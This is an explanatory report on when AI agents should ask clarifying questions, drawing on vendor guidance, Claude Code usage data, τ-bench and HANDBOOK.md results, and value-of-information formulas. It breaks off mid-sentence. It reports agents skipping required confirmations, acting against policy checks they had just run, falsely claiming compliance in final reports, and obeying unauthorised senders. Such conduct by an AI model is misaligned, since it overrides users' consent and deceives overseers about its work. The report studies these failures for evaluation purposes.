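The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and they do not yet fully match it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI usually writes the document up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that its production models do not yet fully follow it. OpenAI updated the Spec again in August 2026. The summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but does not mention clarifying questions.

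### Anthropic's training and plan mode

Anthropic describes asking mainly as something it trains into the model. In a 2026 post on trustworthy agents, it explains that it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. It also trains Claude on a constitution, a document of principles, which favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic accepts that an agent can ask too often, since one that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

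The post gives an example of a pause that OpenAI's current advice would discourage. A user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Under OpenAI's GPT-6 prompt, the agent would read the policy without asking, because reading a file changes nothing. Anthropic's approach makes sense if the drive holds documents that the user wouldn't want an agent to open. Otherwise, the user has to answer a question when the agent could have looked up the cap itself.

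For longer tasks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode. Claude explores the code, asks its questions and then presents a plan, which the user can edit and approve before Claude changes anything. The user can still step in while Claude carries out the plan. Anthropic introduced the mode because some tasks need dozens of actions, and users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. It also found that users mostly want to judge the strategy, not each step. Plan mode is close to OpenAI's agreed scope, with the advantage that Claude has read the code before it asks. Asking the wrong question early also does less harm, because a plan takes less work to change than a finished program.

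According to the documentation that accompanies *Ask User Tool*, the agent in the plan mode of Google's Gemini CLI can write only Markdown files, so it can save a plan but not change the program.

### Tools for asking

*Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes the three attempts Anthropic took to build `AskUserQuestion`, Claude Code's tool for asking users questions. Claude could already ask in plain text, but answering seemed to take users longer than it should.

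1. The team first added a list of questions to the tool that Claude uses to submit a plan. This confused Claude, because it had to produce a plan and questions about the plan at the same time, and the answers might contradict the plan.
2. Next, they had Claude write its questions in a fixed text format, which the program could turn into buttons. Claude usually managed the format, but sometimes it added sentences, left out options or abandoned the structure.
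3. Finally, they built a separate tool that Claude can call at any point. The program shows the questions in a window and stops the loop until the user answers.

The separate tool also made it easier to ensure that Claude offered several options. A fixed list could leave out the answer the user wants, so Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" choice with room for free text.

If the user is slow to reply, a developer can save the session and shut down the program, then resume when the answer arrives. Subagents, the helpers to which Claude delegates parts of a task, can't use the tool. If a subagent needs a fact that only the user knows, it must either guess or report the gap to the main agent, which can ask the user.

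OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide mentions an asynchronous ask tool, `request_user_input_async`. Suppose the airline's customer asks the agent to move the flight and also to explain the rules for carrying a guitar. The agent can ask "07:15 or 19:40?", look up the rules while it waits, and change the booking after the customer replies. A blocking tool would leave the agent idle until the reply, but it would also keep the agent from acting too early if it misjudged which steps depend on the answer.

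GPT-6 Astra tends to ask non-blocking questions like these by default as it works, and OpenAI suggests adjusting the model's prompts to the level of autonomy the application needs. A non-blocking question delays the agent less but still interrupts the user.

### Four tests on one flight

The companies' advice relies on four tests: whether the missing fact matters, whether the agent can reverse a wrong guess, whether the user has already authorised the action, and whether the user is available to answer. All four are shortcuts for weighing the inconvenience of a question against the harm of a wrong guess. The table applies each of the first three tests separately to the customer's request, "move my Friday flight to Monday".

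| Monday flights | Materiality | Reversibility | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:15 and 19:40, no extra charge, and a second change is free | Ask | Book one | Book one |
| The same two flights, but the fare allows only one change | Ask | Ask | Book one |
| Only the 19:40, for €60 more, with a full refund within 24 hours | Ask | Book it | Ask |
| Only the 19:40, no extra charge, and a second change is free | Book it | Book it | Book it |

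No single test is enough. Reversibility alone, the argument in the GPT-5 prompt, would let the agent spend €60 of the customer's money because the customer could claim it back if they noticed in time. Authorisation alone would let the agent put the customer on the 07:15 with no further change possible, since any Monday flight fits the request. Materiality gives sensible answers in all four rows, but it depends on the agent's guess about what matters to this customer, and an agent that thought departure times unimportant would never ask about them.

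OpenAI's GPT-6.2 prompt combines the tests, but the first row is still unclear. The agent should stop for decisions the user needs to make, but not for routine ones. "Morning or evening" could be either, so the model has to judge. A developer can remove the doubt with a specific rule. Under the τ-bench airline policy, for example, the agent would need the customer's explicit "yes" in every row.

The customer's availability mostly affects how the agent asks. A customer who is in the chat can answer within seconds. If the customer emailed the request and then boarded another plane, the reply may take hours, and the cheap seats may sell out. The agent could search first and send a complete proposal, so a one-word reply is enough. If the airline's system allowed it, the agent could also hold a seat on both flights until the customer chooses.

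### How often Claude Code asks

Prompting guides and specifications describe how companies want agents to behave. Figures on how agents behave in ordinary use are rarer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports some from 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude classify them.

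Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did.

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, may ask needless questions, and may be responding to product features such as plan mode. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent could ask more often on them without being any better at choosing when to ask. To tell whether Claude chooses better, the researchers would need to know how often an answer changed what it did next, which the study didn't measure.

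The researchers also grouped the reasons why Claude stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed runs (which Anthropic calls turns). The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
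| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were for vague or incomplete requests, the situation that most advice about clarifying questions covers. A choice between approaches can also be the user's to make, but some users would gladly have left it to Claude. The 21% of stops for diagnostics and test results are the hardest to judge. Claude didn't need to ask if it could have run the tests itself, but it did if the fault appeared only on the user's phone. Missing credentials are a clearer case, since an agent can't and shouldn't invent a password.

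Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). Some of these users may have been supplying a fact that Claude should have asked for, while others were correcting mistakes that no question would have prevented. In another 17% of cases, users interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Claude's questions matter more when users stop checking each action, because a question may then be the only check before Claude acts. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention. But they were more likely to step in after Claude had started than to approve an action beforehand.

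Most runs were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still nearby when Claude asked a question. But the longest 0.1% of runs lengthened from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A blocking question ten minutes into one of these runs could leave Claude idle until the user came back.

These figures come almost entirely from software engineering, where users can test the result and undo most mistakes. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from other companies' agents, and estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected it where there was none. If other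 agents have more to ask on hard tasks, as Claude Code does, more of their questions will come up when a person is less likely to be there to answer.

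## How reliably do agents follow rules about asking and acting?

Anthropic's usage figures show how often Claude Code stops to ask, but not whether an agent obeys a rule such as "get an explicit yes before changing a booking". To test that, researchers need written rules and a customer who makes the same request every time. τ-bench has both, although its scoring doesn't cover many of the agent's intermediate steps.

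### A scripted customer and a hidden database

τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, tests agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets the company's policy as its system prompt and can read or change the database only through tools. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer from a script the agent never sees.

In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop exchanges items only from orders marked "delivered", and a return changes that status, so she can't do both. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the correct outcome is to return the bottle and change nothing else.

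The reward for a conversation is

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

where *r*_action is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and *r*_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required strings, here "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise each is 0, so a single mistake in either makes the whole reward 0. Yao and colleagues refined the scripts through repeated trial runs until each seemed to allow only one correct database. This makes scoring fast and removes the need for a human judge.

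### Success on every attempt

The same agent can succeed with a customer once and fail the next time, because both sides of the conversation vary. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. If it succeeds *c* times in *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. For an agent that succeeds on six of eight attempts:

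- pass^1 = 6/8 = 75%
- pass^2 = 15/28 ≈ 54%
- pass^4 = 15/70 ≈ 21%
- pass^8 = 0%

The more common pass@k requires only one success in *k* attempts. This agent's pass@3 is 100%, because it failed only twice and any three attempts must include a success. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can identify an attempt that works. An airline's customer gets only one attempt, and the airline needs the agent to succeed reliably over thousands of such attempts.

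In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, had a pass^1 of 61.2% in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612⁸), so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and failed others often.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do far better on parts of the τ-bench family. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent helps customers fix problems with their phone service. The average over 30 models is 78.6%. Top scores are lower on other versions. The best of four models on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* in June 2026 was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with 72.9%.

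Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable, because test set-ups can differ. In April 2026, Steel.dev's τ-bench leaderboard had Step-3.5-Flash in first place with 88.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 62.9%. Claude's score came from a test in which GPT-5.2 played the customer, and Steel.dev advises readers to check the notes on each entry's set-up. Small technical choices also affect scores. The official τ²-bench code deletes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, which lowered the score of the model in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) by 3 to 5 points.

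Some of the tasks were also faulty. *PolicyBank* (2026) cites audits that found reference answers contradicting the written policy, so an agent could lose points for obeying it. After *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) removed airline tasks with wrong reference answers or customers who strayed from their instructions, GPT-4o's pass^1 rose from 42.4% to 60.0%. The τ²-bench release used in *MAD-OPD* (2026) includes more than 75 fixes to airline and shop tasks.

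### Skipped confirmations and mixed turns

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an agent asks when it should. The shop's policy, like the airline's, requires an explicit "yes" before any change. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without this confirmation and still earn the full reward, because the final database is the same either way.

This gap is easy to miss. For example, Mishra and colleagues write that an agent that violates any rule "receives zero reward", but the benchmark's own description contradicts this. The gap remains in τ²-bench. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success on its airline and shop tasks by the state of the database and the information the agent conveyed.

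A 2024 experiment gives another reason not to equate success with following the rules. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from GPT-4o's system prompt, its score on the shop tasks fell by only 4.4 points, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense. Its score fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary.

Some direct evidence shows that agents skip confirmations. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks each tool call against formal rules before the call runs. On τ²-bench, more than half of the calls it stopped for lack of authorisation broke the airline's or the shop's rules requiring the user's confirmation. This figure doesn't measure the share of all changes that agents made without asking.

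None of these studies reports how often agents break the one-action rule. The τ-bench reward can't detect a breach, because an extra sentence beside a tool call doesn't change the database. Individual breaches are easy to find, however. In a GPT-4o conversation that Mishra and colleagues print, the agent thanks the customer, says it will check her orders and makes the tool call in the same turn, although the shop's policy forbids this. They annotate two other errors in the conversation but not this one. Claude Sonnet 4 also combined a message with a tool call in the airline conversation described earlier.

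Developers could write a short program to count the responses in their logs that contain both text and a tool call. Checking whether the user consented is harder, because the program has to work out whether a reply such as "sure, whatever's cheapest" approved the particular change the agent made.

### Why agents break written policies

In the conversation that Mishra and colleagues print, the agent proposed the return and both exchanges to Mei Davis, and she agreed. It then processed the return, which changed the order's status, so the shop's software rejected the exchange. The agent had asked for confirmation as required, but the policy made its plan impossible. Confirmation protects the customer only if the agent understands the rules well enough to explain the choice.

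The scoring would also have been odd, because the agent failed only for leaving the two totals out of its messages. The database ended up correct, since the return was the only change that went through.

Mishra and colleagues reviewed up to five GPT-4o attempts at every task and sorted the errors by cause:

- The simulated customer departs from the script. The one playing Mei Davis asked for "cheaper" versions instead of the cheapest.
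- The agent loses part of the request or picks the wrong item.
- The agent breaks a policy rule.
- The agent misreads what the customer wants, for example by treating an exchange as a return.

They attribute many of these errors to long conversations, in which the agent loses track of earlier requests and rules. Yao and colleagues had classified failures by their effects instead. Among 36 failed GPT-4o conversations in the shop, 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information, 25% a wrong decision about which action to take, and 19% a request that the agent only partly completed. *TabAgent* (2026) reports a similar pattern on τ²-bench, with most failures coming from arguments and policy steps and fewer from the choice of tool.

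How reliably agents follow rules also depends on how the rules are structured. Liu and colleagues generated artificial policies and varied how deeply the conditions were nested. "Gold members get two free bags" has depth one. If the number of bags also depends on the cabin and then on the route, the depth is three. The table shows success rates for policies with five kinds of task.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
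|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 82% | 62% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 35% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 17% | 3% |

With twelve kinds of task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 47% at depth one to zero at depth three. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The user gave the whole request in one message, so the failures were not due to the confusion a long conversation can add. The nested rules determined the arguments of tool calls rather than when to ask, but the result is still a reason to prefer a simple rule such as "confirm every change" to one with exceptions inside exceptions.

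### Reminders and checks in code

If agents forget rules during long conversations, developers can repeat the relevant ones. Mishra and colleagues built a system called IRMA that does this. Before the agent reads each customer message, IRMA adds the customer's earlier messages, a short list of applicable rules and a few suggested tools. On the airline tasks, these additions mainly made GPT-4o more consistent, raising its pass^1 only from 42.4% to 45.2% but its pass^5 from 20% to 30%.

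IRMA also tells the agent to ask follow-up questions before it calls a tool. When the researchers replaced this instruction with a standard ReAct prompt and kept the reminders, pass^5 fell from 30% to 22%. However, adding the question-first prompt to ordinary GPT-4o, without the reminders, reduced performance by 12%. An instruction to ask more may help only when the agent is also reminded of the relevant rules.

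A more forceful option is to check the rules in code. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) read the database before each change and reject calls that break a rule, such as a call to cancel an ineligible booking. They fixed a meaningful portion of the τ²-bench airline failures in which the agent had silently left the database in the wrong state. This works for rules that depend on facts in the database. The customer's consent is recorded only in the conversation, so a gate that checks for consent would need access to that too.

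### Longer rulebooks

The τ-bench policies are only a few pages long, and every task in a domain shares the same one. AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark of 707 test cases for instruction-following in agents, doesn't use long policy documents either, according to Liu and colleagues' comparison. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Each of its 65 tasks has its own version of a handbook, with different approval limits, deadlines or named managers, so a model can't rely on a policy it has seen before.

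The grading covers more than τ-bench's. Of 824 automatic checks, 28% test whether the agent did something it should not have done. In one task, the agent has to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already holds 283 events. To pass, it must leave the calendar with exactly 286 events and change nothing in the mailbox.

Thirty model configurations attempted each task four times, and an attempt passed only if it met every check. The best, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% in July 2026. Most of the leading configurations stayed below 25%. Allowing one failed check roughly doubled the leaders' scores, so agents often missed only one requirement.

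Some agents did a required check and then acted against its result. Others falsely claimed in their final reports that they had complied. An agent with both faults could look up who must approve a payment, pay without asking for approval, and report that it had followed the rules.

HANDBOOK.md doesn't test clarifying questions, because its system prompt tells the agent to find what it needs with tools rather than ask the user. But in several tasks the right final step is to stop and notify the person in charge without taking the requested action.

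### Telling the agent how busy the user is

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested more directly whether a prompt can change how much an agent asks. They removed information from tasks that were originally complete and gave the agent an ask tool, with a language model playing the user. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 such tasks three times each under four versions of the system prompt. Three versions ended with a short note about the user:

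- The "supervisor" is sitting with the agent in a live session, waiting to answer questions. The note ends "Do not guess."
- The "standard" user is busy with other work but available, and the agent should ask if it lacks necessary information.
- The "busy executive" should not be disturbed unless going ahead would lead to a factual failure. For minor details, the agent should make a reasonable assumption.

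The score is the average share of each task's checkpoints, or intermediate goals, that the agent met. Without the ask tool it was 39.3%.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 trials | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% |
| Standard | 241 | 63.1% |
| Supervisor | 266 | 64.9% |

Two or three sentences more than doubled the number of questions, but the extra questions had diminishing returns. Removing the executive's note added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Including the supervisor's note, compared with having no note, added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. A developer whose users dislike interruptions might reasonably leave out the supervisor's note.

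The agent's questions depended on the task as well as the notes. It asked 0.99 questions per trial when the missing information was essential and the user was the supervisor, and 0.22 when agents could usually infer the information and the user was the executive.

But each note combines a description of the user with an order. Claude may have responded to "Do not guess" and ignored the description of a live session. Testing "The user is very busy" on its own could have separated the two effects. The prompt without a note was not neutral either, because it already included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the ask tool to get it.

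The experiment tested one model, since superseded, on one set of tasks. Every task had something removed, so the experiment didn't measure how often the supervisor's note would lead the model to ask about complete requests. The scores also don't account for the burden of interruptions, because the simulated user never got tired of answering.

### Conflicting instructions

Rules about asking can also fail because another instruction contradicts them. In HANDBOOK.md, agents often obeyed a plausible request in an email or chat message from someone with no authority to make it. Some tasks also include a legitimate update from the handbook's author, so always following the original handbook wouldn't work either. The agent has to check who sent the message as well as what the sender requested.

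GPT-6 Astra can make the opposite mistake and pause because of an unclear line in a skill file. OpenAI recommends having the model quote that line and distinguish what the skill requires from its own interpretation. It also recommends stating that the user's instructions take precedence over those in a skill.

That ranking suits a programmer whose own skill file contains an old instruction to ask before every edit. It would be dangerous for an airline that kept its refund rules in a skill, because a customer could override them by asking. The airline should put such rules in the system prompt and state that customers can't change them.

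Rules learned in training can be even harder to override. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-32B to follow a policy without having its text in the prompt, then used the prompt to change some of the rules. After ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, the model succeeded on 36% of tasks under the original policy but on none under the changed one. Their improved training method raised these figures to 47% and 25%. Without any training on the policy, the model succeeded on 53% of tasks under the changed version when the full policy was in its prompt. A company that expects to revise its rules about asking therefore has good reason to keep them in the prompt.

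## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

A prompt can make an agent ask more or less often, but the developer still has to decide which questions are worth the interruption. According to decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, an agent should ask when the mistakes an answer would prevent do more harm, on average, than the question does. OpenAI's advice to ask only if the missing information matters is an informal version of this rule. Writing the rule as a formula shows how sure an agent needs to be before it acts without asking.

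### The basic rule

Suppose the airline agent has found two flights for Monday, at 07:15 and 19:40. The customer took an evening flight on eight of their last ten trips, so the agent's best guess is the 19:40, with probability *p* = 0.8 of being right. Let *L* be the loss in euros if the guess is wrong, and *c* the cost in euros of asking, which covers the customer's time and irritation and any delay.

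If the agent books the 19:40 without asking, it loses nothing with probability *p* and *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks and the customer answers correctly, it books the right flight and the only cost is *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a question costs €5. If the fare allows only one change, a customer on the wrong flight has to buy a new ticket for €100. Guessing then has an expected loss of 0.2 × €100 = €20, so the agent should ask. If the customer can change again for €10, the expected loss is 0.2 × €10 = €2, so the agent should book the 19:40 and tell the customer.

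The agent is equally confident in both cases, but it should ask in only one of them. Rearranging the rule gives the confidence it needs before it acts:

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L*

Suppose a clarifying question costs €5 and would prevent a mistake. The agent should then act without asking only if it is more than 95% confident when a mistake costs €100, or more than 50% confident when a mistake costs €10. Some agents use one confidence threshold for everything, which is right only while the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking stay the same.

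### Silence and wrong answers

The basic rule assumes that the customer gives a useful answer. Suppose they do so only with probability *q*, and otherwise ignore the question or reply "I don't mind", so that the agent has to fall back on its guess. Asking then prevents only a share *q* of the expected loss, and the agent should ask when

*q* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

With *L* = 100, a question to a customer who answers half the time is worth €10, so the agent should still ask. If the customer answers one time in five, the question is worth €4, so the agent should guess.

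Most experiments avoid this problem by using a simulated user who always replies. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead studied real people trying to get an AI system to recreate a picture. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and participants could stop answering whenever they liked.

An answer can also be wrong, for example if the customer misremembers the time of a meeting. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, models a question that has a fixed cost and returns the wrong one of two answers with a known probability. If that probability is *e* and the agent does what the customer says, the rule becomes

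(1 − *p* − *e*) × *L* > *c*

With *L* = 100 and *e* = 0.1, the question is worth €10 instead of €20. At *e* = 0.2, the customer's answer is no more reliable than the agent's guess, so the question is worth nothing.

### Value of information

The general theory is much older than language models. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used it in a 1961 book on statistical decisions, and Ronald Howard developed it in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents that can ask several different questions. The value of a question *q* is

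VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) × V(*b*ᵧ) − V(*b*)

where *b* is the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, V(*b*) is the expected value of the best action under those beliefs, *y* is a possible answer, and *b*ᵧ is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The sum runs over all possible answers. At each turn the agent finds the question with the highest VoI(*q*) − *c*. It asks that question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

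Suppose there is also a flight at 18:10. The agent's probabilities are 20% for the 07:15, 30% for the 18:10 and 50% for the 19:40, and any mistake costs €100. Without asking, the agent would book the 19:40, with an expected loss of €50. It could ask one of three questions:

- "Which flight would you like?" removes the whole expected loss, so it is worth €50.
- "Morning or evening?" is worth €20. The agent would correctly book the 07:15 for the 20% of customers who want it, but would still book the wrong evening flight for 30%.
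- "Are you travelling for work?" may be worth nothing. If a "yes" would raise the probability of the 19:40 to 60% and a "no" would lower it to 40%, with neither of the other flights above 40%, the agent would book the 19:40 whatever the answer.

The lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, state that information has no value if it leaves the decision unchanged, and that no question can be worth more than perfect information, which removes all uncertainty. In this example, a question can be worth at most €50. The basic rule is the special case in which the answer removes all uncertainty, so (1 − *p*) × *L* is the expected value of perfect information.

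The question about work also shows how value differs from information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. The answer would tell the agent something about the customer, but nothing it could use. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, it tested one agent that maximised information gain and another that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. Both were about as accurate as an agent that maximised value, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

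### Horvitz's two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a program that read a user's emails in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted help with the message on the screen. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

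Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. The values below are illustrative.

| Option | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Doing nothing has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.6*p*, asking has 0.7 + 0.2*p*, and acting has *p*. To maximize expected value, the program should do nothing when *p* is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.875, and act when it is above 0.875.

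The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants help before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, doing nothing when they want help is worse for them, so LookOut should act at a lower probability. Users could set the values themselves or choose the two thresholds directly. A company could offer its customers a similar setting today, such as "ask me before spending more than €20".

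LookOut could also do part of a task instead of asking or guessing. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the most likely week and left the user to choose. Horvitz recommends this approach because doing less, but correctly, saves the user from having to undo a mistake.

People seem to decide whether to ask in roughly this way. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues gave about 120 participants requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or to act. The rating for asking was about 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none, but no higher with three options than with two. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points. People took uncertainty and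 stakes into account, but the stakes seem to have mattered less than the formula would suggest.

In their other experiment, participants chose a bartender's reply to a customer who asks what drinks there are. When the menu was long, participants were more likely to ask what the customer liked if they didn't already know. When it was short, they tended to list everything. An agent can often list all the possible answers too. If the baggage allowance depends on which of two fares the customer has, and the customer hasn't said, the agent can give both allowances in one sentence instead of asking.

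### Applying the theory to tool arguments

A tool's schema gives the agent a list of what it needs to know. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use that list to decide what to ask. Their system, SAGE-Agent, repeats five steps:

1. The model proposes several candidate tool calls and marks any argument it can't fill in as unknown.
2. The program scores each candidate by multiplying the certainty of its arguments. An argument with a value counts as 1, a missing argument with *n* possible values as 1/*n*, and a missing argument with unlimited possibilities, such as free text, as 0.0001. It then scales the scores so that they add up to 1.
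3. The model writes up to five questions, each aimed at particular arguments.
4. The program calculates the value of each question and subtracts a penalty for repetition.
5. The agent asks the best question, or makes the most likely call if no question is worth asking. An answer narrows the possible values of the arguments, and the process starts again.

For step 4, the program sorts the candidate calls into groups *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on, such that the answer would show which group is right. The value of the question is

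EVPI(*q*) = Σ max π(*G*ₘ) − max π

where max π(*G*ₘ) is the score of the likeliest candidate in group *m*, and max π is the score of the likeliest candidate overall. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. With three equally likely flights, "Which flight?" puts each in its own group, so its value is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 2/3. "Morning or evening?" leaves the two evening flights together, so its value is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

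The penalty is *λ* multiplied by the number of times the agent has already asked about the same arguments, with *λ* = 0.5 in the main experiments. The agent stops asking if the best question's score, after the penalty, is less than a tenth of the most likely call's score. It also stops if it is certain enough of one call or has reached its question limit.

If the 07:15 and the 19:40 are the only options, each call scores 0.5. The question "Which flight?" scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is above the cut-off of 0.05, so the agent asks. If the customer replies "whichever is easier", the agent has learned nothing, and asking again would score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it books one of the two flights.

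This method differs from the basic rule in several ways. It penalizes a question about an argument only if the agent has already asked about that argument. It has no *L*, so the agent is as willing to guess when it cancels a booking as when it searches for flights. It also treats the two flights as equally likely, although this customer nearly always flies in the evening. Suri and colleagues base the scores on the schema to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own output, which is often unreliable.

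The method's most serious weakness is that it treats any value the model fills in as certain. If the model proposes a single call with an invented booking number, the score is 1 and the agent makes the call without asking. The method therefore helps the agent choose a question only if the model first notices that a value is missing.

### Results on ClarifyBench

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on their own benchmark, ClarifyBench, which has 92 tools for documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. The benchmark includes complete requests, ambiguous requests, and infeasible requests that would cause an error if carried out literally. To create many of the ambiguous requests, the researchers removed up to three arguments from a successful tool call and had GPT-4o write requests that left them out. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and makes follow-up requests.

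The table shows results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. "Correct" is the average share of tool calls with the right arguments.

| Method | Ambiguous: correct | Ambiguous: questions per task | Complete: correct | Complete: questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |
| ReAct, with details of the schema in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
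| ProCOT, which reasons about ambiguities first | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
| Active Task Disambiguation, which maximises information gain | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| ReAct with an ask tool | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |

The 7–39% higher coverage that the paper reports on ambiguous tasks is a relative increase, equal to 4–17 percentage points here. Most of the 17-point gain over the plain ReAct agent doesn't require value of information, because an agent with schema details in its prompt gained 13 points without it. Results varied a lot between tasks, so the 4-point lead over the schema-prompted agent is less certain than the drop from 2.56 questions to 1.39.

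SAGE-Agent asked roughly one question per task even when the request was complete. Suri and colleagues describe this as close to the ideal of zero, but the user shouldn't have had to answer those questions. Raising the repetition penalty (*λ*) from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18–27% and changed accuracy by less than 3%.

### The same measure as a training reward

Suri and colleagues also used certainty to train small models on about 9,000 examples from When2Call, the benchmark with four options described earlier. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several responses and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The ordinary reward here included up to 2 points for choosing the right type of action. The new version multiplies these points by a certainty weight:

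- for a tool call, the certainty of the call
- for a question, 1 minus the certainty of the call the model would otherwise make
- for declining or answering directly, 1

A correct question about a missing argument therefore scores 1 point if the argument has two possible values, and almost 2 if the possibilities are unlimited. A correct call with every argument filled in scores the full 2. A call with an invented value can't score these points when the right action was to ask, because the training examples record the right action. SAGE-Agent has no such check when it works for a real user.

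Accuracy on When2Call rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and from 36.7% to 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version. With the ordinary reward, the larger model reached only 45.1%. These are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse. Other methods, compared in a later section, reward the agent for the information it gains by asking.

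### Acting first and accepting corrections

The basic rule also assumes that a wrong guess costs the full *L*. But if the agent says "I've moved you to the 19:40", the customer may notice the mistake and correct it at once. Let *r* be the probability that they notice in time and *k* the cost of a mistake they correct. The expected cost of a wrong guess is then

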